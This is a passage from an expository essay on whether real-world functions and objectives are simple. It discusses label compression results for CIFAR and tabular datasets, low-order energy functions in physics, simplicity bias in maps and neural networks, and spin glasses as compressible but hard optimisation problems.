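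Functions that nobody wrote would be better evidence, provided their tables were small enough that they could have been incompressible. Labelled datasets come close.

### Compressing the labels of datasets

A dataset for classification consists of n examples, each with a label from one of C classes. We can treat the examples as X and the classes as Y, so that the list of labels is the table of a function and takes n log2 C bits. Goldblum and colleagues find upper bounds on the complexity of such tables with neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers called weights. They train a network p to give each possible label y of an example x a probability p(y|x), and then use it to compress the labels:

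1. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, spends about −log2 p(y|x) bits on each label. The whole list takes at most 2 bits more than the sum of these costs.
2. A description of the network takes K(p) bits, plus about 2 log2 K(p) bits to mark where it ends.
3. A decoder that has the examples rebuilds the network, runs it on each example, and uses the probabilities to recover the labels.

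This gives the inequality

K(labels | examples) ≤ (sum of −log2 p(y|x)) + K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + c.

If encoding the labels with the network takes fewer bits per label on average than random guessing, the total saving grows in proportion to the number of labels, n, and eventually exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the network itself.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Its 50,000 training labels take about 166,000 bits to list directly. The code for the network's architecture and the decoder takes about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. To keep the description of the weights short, Goldblum and colleagues adjust only 2,000 to 5,000 numbers, which determine all the weights, and round them coarsely. If, for illustration, these numbers take 30,000 bits and each label takes 1.5 bits on average, the total is 125,000 bits, a saving of 41,000.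 Fewer than one list of labels in 2^41,000 can be compressed that much.

Goldblum and colleagues compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, to far fewer bits than listing them directly would take. They do the same for most of the tabular datasets they try, after cutting every class to the size of the smallest. Otherwise the result could be trivial, since labels that are 95% "no" compress to 0.29 bits each without using the examples.

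Their theorem about random labels, described earlier, follows from the same inequality, because random labels almost certainly need nearly n log2 C bits.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment that provides a control. Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks had enough weights to fit these labels almost perfectly, but they failed on new images. With the original labels, the same kinds of network made few errors on either the training images or new ones. Only the labels had changed, so the original labels must contain a regularity that the random ones lack.

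Goldblum and colleagues also compress the raw contents of two datasets with the standard program bzip2, and count the decompression program in the total:

| Dataset | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

Shuffling preserves how often each symbol occurs, so the difference between the columns comes from the order of the data. If all texts of this length were equally probable, the chance that the reviews would compress this far would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987). But reviews and recordings are inputs, and regular inputs can have random labels, so only the results for labels are evidence about functions.

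### Did people make the labels simple?

The people who labelled the photographs in CIFAR-10 chose classes they could easily tell apart. Nobody publishes a dataset that labels photographs by whether they were taken on an odd-numbered day, which is probably close to random given the images. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn doubt that merely assuming the world is simple can explain the success of machine learning. They suggest that part of the explanation may be how people collect, classify and organise data, which can leave simple patterns for a machine to find. They add that how much this matters varies, since text from the internet, for example, needs hardly any preparation.

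Selection cannot explain everything, however. Some of the tabular datasets record flight delays and clicks on web pages. The people who compiled them chose which columns to include, presumably because they expected a connection with the outcome, but they did not control the outcomes and could have been wrong about the connection. If the labels in such datasets were really random given the columns, picking the most compressible of a million datasets would typically save about 20 bits, and picking the most compressible of 10^30 would save about 100. Larger savings require a real regularity. This argument does not apply to labels that people assign by looking at the example, since they can make those as regular as they like.

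Goldblum and colleagues also test whether different kinds of data share the same regularities. They feed the tabular datasets into a convolutional network, a design meant for images, by turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels then have no special connection, but the network still predicts well. For a classifier h and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

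With δ = 1% and a 10,000-bit classifier, the second term is about 19 percentage points for 100,000 examples and about 6 for a million. The bounds for the convolutional network are close to its actual errors, and Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple functions explains nearly all of its success.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds do not show why simplicity should help. Any weighting of classifiers chosen in advance gives a similar bound, which is tight only if the classifiers that fit the data happen to have high weight. This is a good objection to using simplicity as an explanation. But the question here is whether short classifiers fit real labels, and the compression results show directly that they often do.

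### Energy functions with few coefficients

Physics offers a possible reason why so many functions are simple. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, start from the energy of a physical system, which they write as a polynomial. If the system has n two-valued variables, the polynomial has a constant, a coefficient for each variable, one for each pair, one for each triple, and so on. There are 2^n coefficients in all, enough to express any function, so being a polynomial is no restriction. The energy functions in physics are special for other reasons:

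- They are usually of low order, meaning that each term involves only a few variables.
- Interactions are often local, so most pairs of distant variables have a coefficient of zero.
- Many systems are symmetric, for example because the same law holds at every position.

For 100 variables arranged in a 10 × 10 grid whose opposite edges are joined, these restrictions have the following effect:

| Restriction on the energy function | Coefficients needed |
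|---|---|
| None | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| At most four variables in a term | 4,087,976 |
| At most two variables in a term | 5,051 |
| The same, with only neighbours interacting | 301 |
| The same, with identical laws at every position | 4 |

The last row has a constant, one coefficient for single variables, and one each for horizontal and vertical neighbours.

This evidence applies directly to objectives, because finding a system's lowest-energy state is an optimisation problem. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to data by treating −ln p(x|y) as an energy function, where p(x|y) is the probability that an object of class y produces the image x. If a simple physical process generates the images, this function may also have few coefficients, in which case a small network can approximate it.

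*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) criticises this extension. It accepts that we care about only a tiny fraction of all functions, but argues that low order does not identify the ones that matter in a task such as recognising a dog from pixels. Much of human vision relies on statistical relations among many pixels. A function that captures these relations may still have a short program, but the argument from low-order energy functions does not show that it does.

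Simple laws also do not determine the starting conditions. If an objective depends on a particular patient or piece of metal, its program must describe that patient or metal, and this description may be long even though the laws are simple.

### Maps that favour simple outputs

Another explanation starts from processes that turn random inputs into outputs. Many RNA sequences fold into the same shape, so we can ask how probable each shape x is if we choose the sequence at random. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* gives an upper bound that holds for many such maps:

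P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x)−b).

Here K(x) is an estimate of complexity, usually from a compression program. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the map, and a small sample of outputs is enough to fit them. Because a is positive, frequent outputs must be simple. If a = 1 and b = 0, a shape with a complexity of 40 bits can arise from at most one in 2^40 (about a trillion) sequences, and a shape that arises from one sequence in 1,000 can have a complexity of at most about 10 bits.

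The bound resembles one half of the coding theorem, but it applies to ordinary computable maps instead of universal machines. It is only an upper limit, so a simple output may still be rare. Besides RNA, the paper lists protein structures, models of financial markets and systems of differential equations among the maps that show this bias.

None of this shows that objectives are simple. The bound limits how often complex RNA shapes appear as outputs of folding. Someone searching for a sequence that folds into a useful shape is optimizing a different function, which maps sequences to usefulness, and the bound does not apply to that function.

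The result applies to functions when the outputs of the map are themselves functions. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* gives the example of the perceptron, the simplest neural network. It gives each input bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is positive. The paper goes through every setting of a perceptron with seven input bits. Its seven weights and constant take 3 bits each, so there are 2^24 possible settings. There are 2^128 functions from 7-bit inputs to 0 and 1, so the perceptron can produce at most one in 2^104 of them. Each function it produces has a program made up of the 24 bits of its setting and a description of the perceptron, so the outputs are compressible simply because there are so few settings.

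### Networks that favour simple functions

Larger networks can produce every function on 7-bit inputs, so any bias toward simple functions can't come from an inability to produce the others. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard and three colleagues measure this bias by choosing the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recording which function the network computes each time. They estimate each function's complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which detects repeated patterns in the function's table of outputs.

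If the network's weights are drawn with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that it computes a particular function falls roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's estimated complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel and the network produces simple and complex functions about equally often. By comparison, choosing functions uniformly almost always produces complex ones.

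If the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker, complex functions dominate. Suppose the probability of a function fell as 2^(−0.9K). The total probability of all functions of complexity K would then be proportional to 2^(0.1K), so those with K = 128 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as those with K = 28. Mingard and colleagues weaken the preference by raising the standard deviation to 8. The simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but each has a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14), and complex functions dominate.

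They then train both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fit all the training values, and test them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training values. The network with the stronger preference predicts the remaining values much better when the target function is simple, but both do badly when it is very complex. A learner that chooses uniformly among the functions that fit does no better than chance.

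On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks with a weaker bias toward simple functions also make more errors on new images. The difference in error shrinks when Mingard and colleagues corrupt 25% or 50% of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complex.

These experiments measure networks, so we have to infer what real objectives are like. If networks strongly prefer simple functions and succeed on many real problems, the functions in those problems are probably simple in the same sense. Mingard and colleagues suggest using networks' success in this way to learn about the structure of nature. The inference is reasonable, but it covers only problems on which networks succeed, and researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures.

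Sterkenburg criticises the connection with Solomonoff's theory because every computable predictor corresponds to some measure of description length and so favours functions that are simple by that measure. He finds it interesting that the networks match one popular compression method, but writes that this does not make their preference a stand-in for "the" universal one. He sees the match as a starting point for finding out which data suit the networks. The tables' size supports his objection. They have 128 bits, while Kolmogorov expected the complexity values given by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, so the Lempel-Ziv figure measures repetition in a table, not its Kolmogorov complexity.

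In their joint paper, Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that the world's simplicity cannot then also explain that success. We need only the evidence to judge whether real objectives are compressible, so their objection does not rule out Mingard and colleagues' inference.

Other recent work supports the finding about networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews several studies in which random weights mostly produce simple functions, and notes that random guessing may therefore find weights that fit a simple target in only a few attempts. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping weights small amounts to a strong preference for functions with short programs.

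But the preference for simplicity can be very weak before training. Goldblum and colleagues generate 100-bit sequences with GPT-2, an early language model, and measure each by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. This length averages 98.36 bits for coin tosses and about 98.00 for models with random weights. The difference is less than half a bit, though statistically clear with 100,000 sequences per model. After training on text, the averages fall to between 46 and 61 bits, so almost all the simplicity in this experiment comes from the training data.

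### Compressible but hard to optimise

The evidence from labels shows that short programs exist and that training on ordinary computers can find regularities usable for prediction, unlike the regularity in a cipher with an unknown key. But predicting most values well doesn't guarantee finding the best one, and objectives from physics can be compressible and still very hard to optimise.

The Ising model with random couplings is a standard model of a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms interact in an irregular way. Each coupling favours either equal or opposite values for a pair of atoms, and the objective function to minimise is the total energy. With 100 atoms there are 4,950 couplings, and if they are random, the function almost certainly has no program much shorter than 4,950 bits. A full table of its values has about 10^31 bits, so the function is still extremely compressible.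 It also fits Lin and colleagues' description in one respect, because each term involves only two variables.

Changing one variable affects only 2% of the terms, so local search can usually improve on a random start. However, the couplings conflict. For example, if two of the couplings among three atoms favour equal values and the third favours opposite values, no choice of values satisfies all three. Such conflicts can create many local minima, and finding the lowest energy is NP-hard in general. About 5,000 evaluations are enough to learn the whole function, as in Jansen's example of weighted pairs of bits, but finding its minimum is still hard.

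If we take the couplings from the binary digits of π instead, the program has a constant length however many atoms there are. Nobody knows how to use this to find the lowest energy, so the problem is probably about as hard as before. If every coupling is +1, the program is also short, but the solution is obvious: all the variables should be equal. The assignment problem with 100 people takes about 80,000 bits to specify, sixteen times as many as the random spin glass, but a standard algorithm solves it quickly.
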